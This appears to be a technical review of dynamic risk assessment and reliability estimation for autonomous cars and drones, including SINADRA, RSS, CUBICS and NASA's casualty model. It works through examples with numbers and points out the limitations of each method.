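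## SINADRA and dynamic risk management: the risk of a traffic situation

A car that follows another too closely can drop back a few metres instead of switching to a different controller. Fraunhofer IESE, a German research institute for software engineering, develops methods for such adjustments under the name dynamic risk management. *Towards Dynamic Safety Management for Autonomous Systems* (Weiss and Trapp, 2019) made an early case for this approach, arguing that nobody can predict every situation an autonomous system will meet and that a design that assumes the worst in all of them would cost too much to develop.

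The approach separates two questions. Risk assessment asks how dangerous the present situation is, given what the car intends to do. Capability assessment asks what the car can still do safely, given its faults, the weather and any other machines it works with. Schneider and colleagues arrange the work in a loop:

1. Monitoring collects data about the surroundings, the car's own condition and, where possible, the condition of other vehicles.
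2. Risk assessment predicts how the situation could develop and how much harm could follow.
3. Capability assessment works out which safety guarantees hold at the moment.
4. Risk control uses both results to set limits such as speed and following distance, and keeps performance as high as safety allows.

If rain starts near a school, the wet road reduces the car's ability to brake, and the children make it more likely that the car in front will brake suddenly. Both are reasons to drop back, but they affect different parts of the risk calculation.

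### Time-to-collision and the safe following distance

The simplest measures of danger in traffic use only positions and speeds. Hayward introduced time-to-collision in 1972, and it remains the most used measure of this kind according to *Scenario-Independent Criticality Assessment and Prediction for Vulnerable Road Users in Autonomous Driving* (2026). For two cars in one lane at constant speeds, it is

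time-to-collision = gap / closing speed

A car at 20 m/s (72 km/h) that is 17 metres behind another at 15 m/s has a time-to-collision of 17/5, or 3.4 seconds.

*Criticality Metrics for Automated Driving* (2021) defines time-to-collision in general terms as the earliest time at which the predicted positions of two road users meet, or infinity if they never do. The result therefore depends on the prediction. As long as Uber's software in Tempe predicted that the woman would stand still outside the car's path, her time-to-collision would have been infinite.

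The review also notes that time-to-collision has to be interpreted in light of the car's abilities and surroundings. A car travelling at 20 m/s towards a stationary lorry 60 metres away has a time-to-collision of three seconds, and so does a car 6 metres behind another that is travelling 2 m/s slower. To avoid a collision by steady braking, the first must slow at 3.3 m/s² and the second at only 0.33 m/s². If one car follows another at the same speed, the time-to-collision is infinite even when the gap is 2 metres.

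Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), which *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017) introduced, deals with that last case. It makes the following car responsible for a gap large enough to avoid hitting the leader, even if the leader brakes as hard as it can. The required gap is

d = vρ + ½aρ² + (v + aρ)²/(2b) − u²/(2B)

or zero if the result is negative. Here v and u are the speeds of the follower and the leader, and ρ is the follower's reaction time. The follower may accelerate at up to a while it reacts, and then brakes at b or harder. B is the hardest braking of which the leader is capable.

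If both cars drive at 20 m/s, with a reaction time of 0.5 seconds, a = 2 m/s², b = 6 m/s² and B = 8 m/s², the required gap is 10 + 0.25 + 36.75 − 25 = 22 metres.

Engineers normally fix these values in advance. Human drivers often keep less than the RSS distance, so a car that always keeps it may drive too cautiously for the traffic around it. Schneider and colleagues warn that this caution does not necessarily improve safety. They also object that neither measure uses knowledge of how road users affect one another. For example, a driver who sees a pedestrian step towards a crossing expects the car ahead to brake, even though the car's movement has not changed yet.

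### From another driver's intention to a risk

SINADRA (Situation-Aware Dynamic Risk Assessment) represents this kind of expectation in a Bayesian network. Reich and Trapp (2020) aim to imitate how people reason about risk with uncertain knowledge. An earlier dissertation at Fraunhofer IESE rated collisions by their severity and by how well the car could control the situation, but it left out road layout, lighting, weather and traffic rules so that its measures would work anywhere. SINADRA adds these factors as influences on risk.

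*Towards a Software Component to Perform Situation-Aware Dynamic Risk Assessment* (Reich, Wellstein and colleagues, 2021) describes open-source software that implements the framework in four steps. An invented example shows how these steps could work when the two cars above are now 17 metres apart and approaching a pedestrian crossing.

First, the software identifies the class of situation, here following a car towards a crossing. The second step uses a Bayesian network to predict the other driver's intention:

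| | Keeps speed | Brakes gently | Brakes hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian waiting | 40% | 50% | 10% |
| Nobody waiting | 95% | 4.5% | 0.5% |

The camera software gives only an 80% probability that the figure at the kerb is a pedestrian. The probability of hard braking is then 0.8 × 0.10 + 0.2 × 0.005, or 8.1%.

In the third step, each intention becomes a distribution of trajectories. Suppose that when the leader brakes hard, it slows at between 6 and 8 m/s², with every value equally likely. If the follower holds its speed for half a second and then brakes at 6 m/s², it needs 43.3 metres to stop. It hits the leader if the leader brakes harder than about 7.6 m/s², which happens in 20% of the hard-braking trajectories and none of the gentle-braking ones.

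The final step combines these results into a collision probability of 0.081 × 0.20, or 1.6%, with a worst possible impact at about 14 km/h. With nobody at the kerb, the probability would be 0.1%. The positions and speeds are identical in the two cases, so neither time-to-collision nor the RSS distance would distinguish them. Dropping back to 18.4 metres would eliminate the risk in this model without a change of controller.

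Reich and colleagues demonstrated the software in the CARLA simulator by estimating the risk that a front vehicle brakes, as an example of how to use the component. A decision manager would mainly need the estimates to be calibrated, and most of the uncertainty lies in the intention table. If drivers at this crossing brake hard for 30% of waiting pedestrians, the true risk is 4.9%, three times the estimate. Traffic recordings can supply such probabilities for common manoeuvres, and a thesis connected with the project used German motorway data to build a network for lane changes. Recordings of hard braking at one particular kind of crossing are much scarcer.

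### A network for cars that cut in

*Enhancing Safety Standards in Automated Systems Using Dynamic Bayesian Networks* (Talluri, Madsen and Weidl, 2025) presents a related method, with a larger published test, for predicting whether a car in the next lane is about to cut in. The method uses a dynamic Bayesian network, which links copies of one network across successive moments so that earlier observations influence the present estimate. The network updates ten times a second and has three parts: evidence of a lane change, a check of the sideways clearance and a check of the time-to-collision.

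The evidence of a lane change is the product of two S-shaped curves, one for the other car's sideways speed and one for its sideways distance. The speed factor is 0.06 when the car is not drifting, 0.48 when it drifts towards the lane at 0.3 m/s, and 0.84 at 0.5 m/s. The two safety checks give only a yes or no, so the probability is that of the other driver's manoeuvre, not of the harm that could follow.

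Talluri and colleagues added the network to a model of a careful human driver and compared it with other safety models in simulation. These are the shares of scenarios that ended in a crash:

| Model | Low speed (10–60 km/h) | High speed (70–130 km/h) |
|---|---|---|
| Human driver model alone | 23.40% | 25.30% |
| RSS | 5.52% | 10.62% |
| Fuzzy safety model | 5.66% | 11.75% |
| Bayesian network | 6.81% | 9.22% |

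The network greatly improved the driver model it extends. It had fewer crashes than RSS at high speed and more at low speed. This may be partly because its S-shaped curves came from a scenario with one car at 100 km/h and the other at 60 km/h. The crash percentages depend on the chosen grid of scenarios, which includes cases where a car at 10 km/h cuts in front of one at 130 km/h, so they are not crash rates for real traffic.

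SINADRA could in principle react earlier, before the other car starts to drift, because a slow lorry ahead of that car gives its driver a reason to change lanes. The advantage depends on how reliably such causes predict behaviour, which the cut-in experiment does not test because its network uses only movement data.

### Chance constraints with an emergency brake in reserve

Ulmen, Wellstein and colleagues (2023), in *Stochastic MPC with Situation-Aware Dynamic Risk Assessment for Autonomous Driving*, feed SINADRA's predictions directly into a controller. Model predictive control plans a short sequence of commands that minimises a cost, carries out the first command and then plans again. In the stochastic version, a plan may break a safety limit with a small probability ε. For a collision limit, such a chance constraint could take the form

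sum over behaviours k of P(k) × P(collision | k, plan) ≤ ε

SINADRA's Bayesian network gives the probability P(k) of each of the other driver's behaviours. If a violation occurs, an emergency braking assistant takes over. Ulmen and colleagues report less conservative driving without additional safety violations. They suggest that the manufacturer, or even the customer through a safe interface, could set how often the assistant intervenes.

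In the crossing example, a limit of 1% would make the car increase its gap from 17 to about 17.5 metres when the camera reports a pedestrian. When nobody is waiting, the leader has only a 0.5% probability of braking hard, so the same limit would accept a gap of 9 metres, at which every hard stop ends in a collision. This kind of constraint limits the probability of a violation regardless of its severity, so ε has to be far smaller if a violation could kill someone.

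The right value of ε also depends on the emergency brake. In the ReSonAte simulations, emergency braking succeeded in 83% of cases in light rain and 4% in heavy rain. If ε is 1% and the brake's failures are independent of the violations, the probability of a collision would be 0.17% in light rain and 0.96% in heavy rain. A setting that a customer chose for light rain would therefore make a collision nearly six times as likely in heavy rain, unless the car also assesses its own capabilities.

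### Certificates for a tractor and a baler

Capability assessment is harder when machines from different manufacturers work together. *WAP* (Schneider, Trapp and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this with a round baler, which collects cut hay and rolls it into bales. The baler's software controls the speed and steering of the tractor that pulls it, and stops the tractor whenever a bale is ready. Available products of this type work only for fixed pairs of machines whose makers have analysed the combination in advance.

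A conditional safety certificate, or ConSert, replaces that joint analysis with conditions that the machines check when a farmer connects them. Each certificate lists the guarantees a machine can offer and the demands that other machines must meet first. It can also require runtime evidence, which is any yes-or-no check during operation, such as whether the tractor is far from houses. Safety experts or an authorised body examine the argument behind the certificate before the machine goes on sale.

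One danger is that the tractor starts moving by itself while stationary. Near houses, where the example puts bystanders at risk during 1% to 10% of operating time, protection against this must meet level d of the agricultural safety standard. Elsewhere the less demanding level c is enough. The baler's certificate therefore offers three guarantees, shown here with simplified conditions:

| Guarantee | Condition | Permitted operation |
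|---|---|---|
| High | Tractor guarantees level d | Full automation everywhere |
| Medium | Tractor guarantees level c AND position is far from houses | Full automation in those areas |
| Default | None | No automatic steering or starting from standstill |

The evaluation begins with machines that depend on no others, such as a sensor on the front of the tractor. They pass their guarantees upwards until the baling software can determine its own. If the tractor offers only level c, the baler may work automatically in a remote field but loses that permission as it approaches a village. It also loses permission if the positioning evidence fails, because the condition is then false. The positioning system itself has to be safe, and the example assumes that it is.

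These certificates use only simple logic, so engineers can develop them with ordinary safety methods. The disadvantage is that a tractor just short of level d counts the same as one that barely reaches level c. Schneider and colleagues suggest calculating with probabilities as an extension. For learned components, this would require knowing how reliable each one is in current conditions, which is the subject of CUBICS.

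### An error probability for every output

An uncertainty wrapper is software around a learned component that attaches an error probability to each output. It treats the component as a black box and estimates this probability from the conditions in which the component is working. For a network that reads traffic signs, these might include rain, darkness and dirt on the lens. A decision tree divides past cases by such conditions into groups with similar error rates. Engineers then calculate a cautious upper limit on the error rate in each group, using representative data that was not used to build the tree. A separate model estimates the probability that the component is outside its intended scope, as when a network built for German signs is used in another country.

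The tree has sharp boundaries, so a slight increase in rain can move an image into another group and abruptly change its error probability. *A Study on Mitigating Hard Boundaries of Decision-Tree-based Uncertainty Estimates* (2022) addresses this weakness.

*Timeseries-aware Uncertainty Wrappers for Uncertainty Quantification of Information-Fusion-Enhanced AI Models* (Groß, Kläs and colleagues, 2023) extended the method to series of images. As a car approached a sign, the paper's network misread 7.89% of the images. A majority vote over the images so far reduced the error rate to 5.57% on average, and to 3.69% by the tenth image.

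The error probability of the vote is harder to calculate, because dirt on the sign can cause errors in several images at once. Multiplying the images' error probabilities as if they were independent was by far the most overconfident method in the experiment. Always taking the highest of these probabilities was very cautious. The best method used a second decision tree with extra information, such as the share of earlier answers that agreed with the vote. It showed no measurable overconfidence on the test data, and for 65.9% of cases it guaranteed an error probability of at most 0.72%, with 99.9% confidence.

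Even so, a limit of 0.72% is high for a safety function. At this confidence level, n independent cases without an error support a limit of about 6.9/n. The smallest groups in the experiment's trees had 200 cases, so their limit could not be below 3.4%. A limit of one in a million would require 6.9 million correct cases in a single group. The calibration images were also not independent, because Groß and colleagues took them from 392 recorded approaches and reused each approach with 28 sets of simulated weather and other disturbances.

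### Adjusting the following distance

In a convoy of trucks, a short gap saves fuel by reducing air resistance. Under the RSS formula, the follower can safely keep a shorter gap if it knows that the leader's maximum braking is lower than assumed. If the leading truck in the earlier example could brake at no more than 6 m/s² instead of 8, the required gap would fall from 22 to 13.7 metres. *Engineering a sustainable world by enhancing the scope of systems of systems* (2024) describes how the leader could send its braking limit to the follower, either once when the convoy forms or continuously as the road surface changes.

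*Architectural patterns for handling runtime uncertainty of data-driven models in safety-critical perception* (Groß, Adler and colleagues, 2022) examines a learned component that estimates the friction under the leader's tyres. Underestimating the friction is dangerous because the leader can brake harder than the follower expects. One remedy is to replace an uncertain estimate with the highest possible value, 1.1. Another is to add a margin that depends on the uncertainty.

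Suppose the component estimates a friction of 0.64 on wet asphalt, with normally distributed errors and a standard deviation of 0.05. The true value then has a one in a million chance of exceeding 0.88. Using 0.88 instead of 1.1 lowers the leader's assumed maximum braking from 10.8 to 8.6 m/s², so the follower can drive closer.

They simulated speeds of 60 to 80 km/h in varied weather. The acceptable probability of an underestimate was either fixed or varied between one in 100,000 when a driver was supervising and one in a million otherwise. The average required distances were:

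| Treatment of the leader's friction | 0.1 s reaction | 0.8 s reaction |
|---|---|---|
| Always the worst case | 14.67 m | 33.35 m |
| One error estimate from design time | 13.73 m | 32.41 m |
| Replace doubtful values, fixed limit | 12.65 m | 31.33 m |
| Replace doubtful values, varying limit | 12.31 m | 30.99 m |
| Add a margin, fixed limit | 10.64 m | 29.32 m |
| Add a margin, varying limit | 10.36 m | 29.04 m |

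The best method saves 4.3 metres at either reaction time, which is 29% of the shorter distance and 13% of the longer one. About 2 metres of this saving comes from using the whole distribution of possible friction values instead of a single estimate. Varying the limit with supervision adds only about 0.3 metres.

These savings depend on the assumed distribution of the errors. A one-in-a-million limit lies almost five standard deviations from the estimate, where real sensor errors may be far more common than a normal distribution predicts. The limit is also 7,200 times stricter than the best guarantee in the traffic-sign experiment. *Architecting Safer Autonomous Aviation Systems* (2023) objects that the method is circular, because the car needs reliable perception to determine how reliable its perception is.

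Varying the limit is also dangerous if engineers divide driving into many narrow situations. Each situation then becomes rare enough to seem to need little protection, although the total risk is unchanged. The car safety standard ISO 26262 therefore forbids divisions so fine that they inappropriately lower the safety requirements.

### The last line of defence

Schneider and colleagues do not rely on risk assessment alone for safety. Safety standards set integrity levels, which determine how rigorously engineers must guard a function against faults in hardware and software. They consider it an open research question whether AI-based risk models can be protected as effectively as conventional software. They therefore keep a simple conventional mechanism as the last line of defence and hope that the layers above it work well enough that the car rarely needs it.

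This mechanism can help only if the car leaves enough room. In the crossing example, with a gap of 17 metres, the follower collided in a fifth of the hard-braking cases even though it braked as hard as it could. An emergency brake with the same reaction time and tyres would do no better. It needs a gap of 18.4 metres to avoid a collision when the leader brakes as hard as possible, however unlikely that is.

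Reliable information that the leader cannot brake harder than 6 m/s² reduces the distance the emergency brake needs to 10 metres, so the car can follow more closely and still be fully protected. But a prediction that the leader probably will not brake leaves the needed distance at 18.4 metres. If the car moves closer than that because of such a prediction, it relies on a probability from the Bayesian network in the cases where the emergency brake would fail to prevent a collision. A cautious design would shorten the gap only on evidence about what the vehicles can physically do, and would use predictions of intention only to lengthen the gap beyond the needed distance or to slow down early.

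## CUBICS: how reliable a learned component is in present conditions

A learned component's reliability depends on the conditions it operates in. Suppose a camera system detects 99% of pedestrians in dry daylight and 80% in rain. If it encounters 5% of pedestrians in rain and the rest in dry daylight, it detects about 98% overall and misses 2%. That 2% is twice the miss rate in dry daylight (1%) but only a tenth of the miss rate in rain (20%). If it encounters half of them in rain, the same system detects only 89.5% overall.

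An uncertainty wrapper addresses this by sorting test cases into groups with similar error rates before the component enters service. *CUBICS*, which Benjamin Herd, Jessica Kelly and Mario Trapp published in August 2026, defines the groups in advance and keeps updating each group's failure rate from field data. The data can come from shadow mode, in which a component runs in a vehicle without controlling anything.

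### A contract for each situation

CUBICS divides the operational design domain into situations. Engineers choose dimensions such as rain (yes or no), wind (high or low) and time (day or night). Each combination of values is one situation, so these three dimensions give eight situations. In the component's contract, the assumptions give the probability of each situation, and the guarantees give the probability that the component works properly in that situation, for example by not missing a pedestrian.

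Both parts consist of opinions in subjective logic, a form of probability calculation that also records how much evidence supports each number. An opinion about a yes-or-no claim contains belief b, disbelief d and uncertainty u, which add up to 1, and a base rate a, the probability of the claim before any evidence arrives. Let r be the number of successes, s the number of failures and n = r + s + W, where W is a constant called the prior weight. Then

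b = r/n, d = s/n and u = W/n

A larger W means that it takes more evidence to reduce the uncertainty. The expected reliability is the belief plus a share of the uncertainty:

E = b + a × u

With W = 2 and a = 0.5, two situations with very different amounts of evidence compare as follows:

| | 95 successes, 5 failures | 3 successes, no failures |
|---|---|---|
| Belief | 0.93 | 0.60 |
| Disbelief | 0.05 | 0 |
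| Uncertainty | 0.02 | 0.40 |
| Expected reliability | 0.94 | 0.80 |

Herd and Heinemann (2026), in *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments*, point out that E equals the estimate from Laplace's rule with these settings. The opinion also corresponds to a Beta distribution, which shows how plausible each possible reliability is. Under this distribution, the chance that the true reliability is below 0.9 is 5% in the first situation and 66% in the second.

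A decision manager that minimises the expected loss of a single action needs only E. Engineers also need the uncertainty if they must guarantee a reliability of at least 0.9 or decide where to test next. The uncertainty also shows how much E depends on the base rate a. Lowering a from 0.5 to 0.1 reduces E from 0.80 to 0.64 in the second situation and hardly changes it in the first.

### Combining situations and sharing evidence

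The component's overall reliability is an average, weighted by how often each situation occurs:

E(overall) = sum over situations i of P(i) × E(i)

If the first situation makes up 90% of driving and the second 10%, the result is 0.93. If they are equally common, it is 0.87. Pooling the counts (98 successes and 5 failures) gives 0.94 in either case, because it weights each situation by how often it was tested, not by how often the car encounters it. When the shares are known exactly, the uncertainty is also a weighted average. For the 90–10 split it is 0.06, three times the pooled value of 0.02.

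CUBICS calculates the probability of each situation by multiplying the probabilities of its conditions, which is correct only if the conditions are independent. Suppose 2% of driving happens in fog and 10% happens at dawn. Multiplying these gives a 0.2% probability of driving in fog at dawn, but if fog forms only at dawn, the true probability is 2%.

The car's current situation may also be uncertain. CUBICS then divides each outcome among the possible situations according to their probabilities. For example, if the component fails when the first situation has a probability of 0.8 and the second 0.2, CUBICS counts 0.8 of a failure for the first and 0.2 for the second.

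This rule does not use the failure itself as evidence about the situation. In the example, failures are more than three times as likely in the second situation, so Bayes' rule raises that situation's probability from 20% to 46%. More data does not remove the resulting bias. Suppose the true reliabilities are 0.95 and 0.70, the situations are equally common, and the car always assigns 80% to one situation and 20% to the other, with these probabilities correctly calibrated. In the long run, CUBICS would estimate reliabilities of 0.87 and 0.78, making the difficult situation look safer than it is.

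### Tests with known failure rates and street images

In the first test, Herd, Kelly and Trapp simulated 5,000 operating cycles in eight situations and set a failure rate for each situation. The estimates started from almost no evidence and approached the true values, with more uncertainty remaining in rare situations. The simulated failures followed the method's own assumptions, and the software was always given the true situation. The test therefore confirms that the counting works, but it did not use the rule for sharing evidence.

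The second test used BDD100K, a collection of 100,000 annotated driving images. Herd, Kelly and Trapp trained a YOLOv12 object detector and applied it to the 10,000 validation images. They counted each annotated person as a success if the network detected them and a failure if not.

| Situation | Detected | Missed | Expected reliability | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All images pooled | 16,101 | 8,549 | 0.653 | 0.0001 |
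| Clear, daytime | 2,758 | 1,484 | 0.650 | 0.0005 |
| Rain, night | 218 | 157 | 0.581 | 0.005 |
| Fog, dawn or dusk | 5 | 17 | 0.250 | 0.083 |

The pooled figure is about right for clear days but far too high for foggy dawns. Although 22 people is a small sample, the difference is too large to attribute to chance if the detections were independent, because a detector with the pooled reliability would find five or fewer of 22 people less than once in 10,000 such samples. However, several people often appear in one image, so the 22 may come from only a few scenes. There was even less evidence for trucks on foggy nights, because the images contained only one and the network missed it. The raw success rate for that case would be zero, whereas CUBICS gives an expected reliability of 0.33 with an uncertainty of 0.67.

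Combining the situations according to their shares in the dataset gives an expected reliability of 0.653 for people, the same as pooling them, because the counts and the shares came from the same images. The combined opinion has 21 times the uncertainty of the pooled one, and this ratio is between 15 and 25 for the four object classes reported. The expected reliability differs from the pooled figure only if the mix of conditions differs from the dataset's. For example, if 50% of people appeared on clear days, 30% on rainy nights and 20% in foggy dawns, the expected reliability would fall to 0.55.

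These results come from real images, but they measure detections, not accidents. A distant, half-hidden pedestrian counts the same as one directly in front of the car, a limitation that Herd, Kelly and Trapp acknowledge.

### When the car misreads its surroundings

To test the effect of a faulty weather sensor, Herd, Kelly and Trapp moved up to half of the clear-day evidence into the records for snowy nights or foggy dawns. The estimates for both became too optimistic. The error was moderate for snowy nights, which had plenty of evidence of their own, and larger for foggy dawns.

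They conclude that the method is robust to moderate errors of this kind, partly because the uncertainty increases as misassigned evidence accumulates. But under their formula for u, the uncertainty decreases in the situation that receives the misassigned evidence. With the published counts, moving 1% of the clear-day evidence to foggy dawns would raise the expected reliability there from 0.25 to 0.51 and reduce the uncertainty from 0.083 to 0.030. The car would then rely more on its detector in fog, and the lower uncertainty would make that seem better justified.

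Dividing the design domain more finely would leave many situations with almost no data. For example, five dimensions with four values each produce 1,024 situations. CUBICS also gives old observations the same weight as new ones, so a long record of good performance can hide a recent decline.

### Reacting quickly to new failures

Herd and Heinemann use a different update rule to make the reliability estimate react faster, and they tested it on a simulated traffic cone detector. In design-time tests, the detector found 2,334 cones and missed 106, giving an expected reliability of 0.956. With ordinary counting, ten more misses in a row would lower this only to 0.952.

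The new rule evaluates windows of ten images. An image counts as a violation if the detector misses at least half of the cones within a set distance. The rule adds the window's evidence to the existing opinion, then moves part of the belief to disbelief in proportion to the evidence of violations, so one bad image in ten has an immediate effect. With a one-to-one proportion, a belief of 0.95 falls to 0.87. In one simulated scene, where cones probably hid one another, belief in the detector dropped and then recovered slowly.

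Herd and Heinemann deliberately depart from Bayes' rule, so the resulting number no longer estimates how often the detector succeeds. It is more useful as a warning than as a probability, and a decision manager could not safely use it to calculate expected losses.

Their monitor also received the true position of every cone from the simulator. A real car that misses a pedestrian usually has no record of the miss. Learning failure rates from operation therefore requires another way to identify failures, such as a second type of sensor or people who label recordings afterwards. If the second sensor fails in the same conditions as the first, the worst failures may never be counted.

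### Two Bayesian networks that connect components to the system

Herd, Kelly and Trapp suggest that the guarantees of a perception component could serve as evidence for the assumptions of a planning component. They leave composing several components to future work. Even for one component, it is not simple to get from detection rates to safety, because a car takes many images of the same pedestrian and fog can make it miss the pedestrian in all of them.

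Two systems from 2025 use Bayesian networks to connect a component's uncertainty to the vehicle's safety. One, a self-parking car by Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance, must not hit a pedestrian while it is moving. The variables in its network are the events in the fault tree for such a collision and the operating conditions that contribute to them, such as fog, darkness and speed. If two independent causes have probabilities of 10% and 5%, an AND gate gives the resulting event a probability of 0.5%, and an OR gate gives it 14.5%.

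The network also includes three kinds of evidence about the object detector:

- how well its training data covers the relevant scenarios
- how much its output varies when the software randomly switches off parts of the neural network
- how well its outputs match the correct answers in tests

The network's output during driving is a confidence in the evidence that supports the car's safety argument, not a collision rate.

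Experts normally supply the initial conditional probabilities, and engineers can refine them with simulation data. Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance demonstrated the confidence score in the CARLA simulator, but they did not test whether low scores preceded more collisions. They also used simulation data to learn limits for the design domain, but two of the printed rules contradict each other. At 60 km/h in dry weather, with suitable light and visibility, the car is inside its design domain under one rule and outside it under the other.

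*Incorporating Failure of Machine Learning in Dynamic Probabilistic Safety Assurance* (Arshadizadeh, Asgari and colleagues, 2025) examines a convoy in which a neural network reads speed-limit signs. A method called SafeML compares the colours in each image with those in the training images of the sign the network predicts. It uses the Wasserstein distance, the smallest average shift that would turn one set of values into the other. A resampling test converts the distance into a p-value for each colour channel, and SafeML flags the image if any p-value is 0.01 or less.

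The Bayesian network combines this flag with the vehicle's speed, its distance from the vehicle ahead and the quality of its sensors. It then assigns probabilities to six system states, from fully safe to a critical failure of the learned component. In the last state, the vehicle falls back to a simpler form of cruise control. Grouping the middle four states in pairs gives:

| Image flagged | Speed | Fully safe | Minor concern | Elevated or high risk | Critical failure |
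|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | Within the limit | 42% | 25% | 28% | 4% |
| No | Above the limit | 10% | 29% | 56% | 4% |
| Yes | Within the limit | 2% | 9% | 34% | 54% |
| Yes | Above the limit | 3% | 14% | 40% | 42% |

The flag matters most when the network misreads a sign. Without SafeML, a vehicle exceeding the true speed limit could still appear fully safe, because the software compared its speed with the wrong limit. The flag makes the critical state the most likely one even if speed and distance look normal.

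The sign images and the SafeML results are real data, but Arshadizadeh and colleagues do not explain where the conditional probabilities in their Bayesian network come from. The 54% therefore measures how strongly the network responds to a flag, not how often flagged images lead to danger. Even with no flag and a legal speed, the network assigns a 28% probability to states that call for braking. A vehicle that acted on the most likely state would drive on, but one that weighed expected losses might brake almost all the time.

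SafeML can also raise false alarms. In two of the eight flagged cases that Arshadizadeh and colleagues list, the neural network had read the sign correctly. They consider an unnecessary fallback harmless, but frequent fallbacks would undermine the purpose of a convoy. Their tests focused on misread signs and do not show how often SafeML flags ordinary images. The rate could be high, because a single photograph usually has a narrower range of brightness than a set of thousands of training images.

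### Accident rates across driving conditions

Popov (2025), in *Dynamic safety assessment of Autonomous Vehicle based on Multivariate Bayesian Inference (DyAVSA)*, skips the components and estimates the probability of an accident per mile directly. As in CUBICS, the overall figure is a weighted average:

P(accident per mile) = sum over conditions i of P(i) × P(accident per mile | i)

Each car learns the shares P(i) from its own driving. The accident probabilities can come from the whole fleet, which gathers evidence much faster than one car.

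Popov illustrates this with five conditions and five cars that each drive 100 miles. Before these miles, every car expects to spend 10% of its driving in the most dangerous condition. Car 1 then drives 7 miles in it and car 3 drives 45. In one version of the example nobody has an accident, and in the other car 3 has two. Popov reports full probability distributions, and these averages follow from the stated assumptions:

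| Expected accidents per 1,000 miles | Car 1 | Car 3 | Fleet average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the 100 miles | 2.3 | 2.3 | 2.3 |
| No accidents, own data only | 2.1 | 3.0 | – |
| No accidents, fleet accident data | 1.9 | 2.6 | 2.5 |
| Two accidents, own data only | 2.1 | 4.0 | – |
| Two accidents, fleet accident data | 2.2 | 3.4 | 3.2 |

Car 3's expected accident rate rises even when nobody has an accident, because the car turns out to drive much more often in dangerous conditions. The fleet average does not show this difference between the cars. With separate estimates, a manufacturer could warn only the owners of cars like car 3 instead of recalling every vehicle.

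The accident rate in the present condition is more relevant to choosing a controller at a given moment than a car's average rate. With the fleet's accident-free data, the expected rate is 4.7 accidents per 1,000 miles in the most dangerous condition and 1.2 in the safest. A decision manager would still need the rates for the same conditions under the safe controller.

In Popov's example, the fleet's average estimates for the affected conditions rise after the two accidents, from 6.6 to 7.0 and from 2.5 to 3.2 per 1,000 miles. So Popov's conclusion that the estimates are still more optimistic than before does not follow from these numbers.

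All the accident probabilities and mileages in the example are invented. Popov looked for suitable field data, but the American, British and German accident databases lacked the necessary detail. The assumed accident rates also make learning look quick. The higher of Cruise's estimated rates is one collision with a risk of serious injury per 10 million miles. At that rate, a fleet would have to drive a billion miles to expect one such collision in a condition that makes up 1% of its driving.

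The calculation also treats the accident probabilities in different conditions as independent, although one software fault could cause accidents in several conditions. Popov found that a correlation of 0.9 between these probabilities would roughly quadruple the variance of the overall accident probability.

Another approach combines traffic measurements with assumed failure probabilities. Popov (2026), in *Safety Assessment of Autonomous Vehicles*, presents Markov models in which hazards arise on the road and the car may detect them at once, late or never. In the first model, the frequency of hazards comes from drone recordings of German motorways. *Stochastic Modeling of Road Hazards on Intersections and their Effect on Safety* (2025) extends this kind of model from one operating condition to several.

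In the motorway model, overlooking a hazard for one to three seconds had no visible effect on safety. This result assumes that an overlooked hazard leads directly to an accident only one to five times in 100,000. Safety depended far more on the reliability of the safety monitor, which is the last protection once the car has detected a hazard. A car encounters about 197 hazards an hour, or 1.8 million in 9,100 hours of driving. Even if the monitor allowed an accident in only one hazard in a million, the probability of at least one accident in that time would be about 83%.

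## Drones: failure probability and casualties on the ground

A drone that loses power is more likely to kill someone over a busy market than over a river. Dynamic Simplex gave every collision the same weight, but for a falling drone, engineers can calculate the severity from physical quantities such as the drone's size, where it will probably land and how many people are there. NASA has built this calculation into software that can make a drone continue, return or land. SafeDrones, a tool from a European research project, estimates the other part of the risk, the probability that the drone will fail.

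### Expected deaths per flight hour

In its simplest form, the calculation multiplies four quantities:

expected deaths per flight hour = crashes per flight hour × people per square metre × lethal area × probability of death if struck

The lethal area is the patch of ground on which the falling drone would hit anyone present. Suppose, with invented figures, that a delivery drone crashes once in 10,000 flight hours, has a lethal area of 5 m² and kills 30% of the people it hits. Over a district with 0.005 people outdoors per square metre (5,000 per square kilometre), the result is

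0.0001 × 0.005 × 5 × 0.3 = 7.5 × 10⁻⁷

or one death in 1.3 million flight hours. On a route along a river with a few boats, the density might be 0.00002 people per square metre, which gives

0.0001 × 0.00002 × 5 × 0.3 = 3 × 10⁻⁹

or one death in 330 million flight hours. If a damaged motor made a crash 1,000 times as likely, the drone over the river would be only four times as dangerous as the healthy drone over the city.

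### NASA's framework

Ancel, Capristan and colleagues (2017), in *Real-time Risk Assessment Framework for Unmanned Aircraft System (UAS) Traffic Management (UTM)*, describe software that repeats such a calculation throughout a flight. A Bayesian network first estimates the probability of an unpowered descent, the only kind of loss of control this version covers. Its inputs are the battery's charge and voltage, the GPS signal, radio link quality and wind speed.

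A second module predicts where the drone would land if it lost power now. It assumes that the drone flies level for about 2.5 seconds while its forward speed decays, then falls at its terminal velocity

v = √(2W / (ρSC))

where W is the drone's weight, ρ the density of the air, S the drone's reference area and C its drag coefficient. The software repeats the prediction many times with slightly different values for the wind, the drag and the timing. The spread of the landing points gives the potential crash area. Wind can move this area a long way. A drone that takes five seconds to fall and drifts at 10 m/s lands 50 metres downwind, perhaps in a crowd instead of on an empty lawn.

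The third module divides the crash area into grid cells and adds up

expected casualties = sum over cells k of P(impact in k) × casualty area × people per square metre in k

It does this separately for people outdoors and under different types of roof, because a roof gives some protection. For people outdoors, the casualty area is

(w + 2r) × (l + h/tan γ + 2r)

where w and l are the drone's width and length, r and h are the radius and height of a person, and γ is the angle of descent. For a drone one metre across and a person 1.8 metres tall with a radius of 0.3 metres, the area is 5.4 m² at 45° and 2.6 m² in a vertical fall.

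In a simulated flight over NASA's Langley Research Center, a battery fault raised the probability of an unpowered descent to 80% for about a minute. The software rated the consequences as minimal because the expected casualties from a crash there were below 0.1. A second fault raised the probability to 85% while a strong wind pushed the predicted crash area towards an outdoor gathering. Expected casualties rose above 0.8, and the risk rating went from low to high.

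The example shows how the modules work together, but Ancel and colleagues filled the Bayesian network with arbitrary data and did not validate the framework. They considered accident records for small drones too varied for meaningful statistics.

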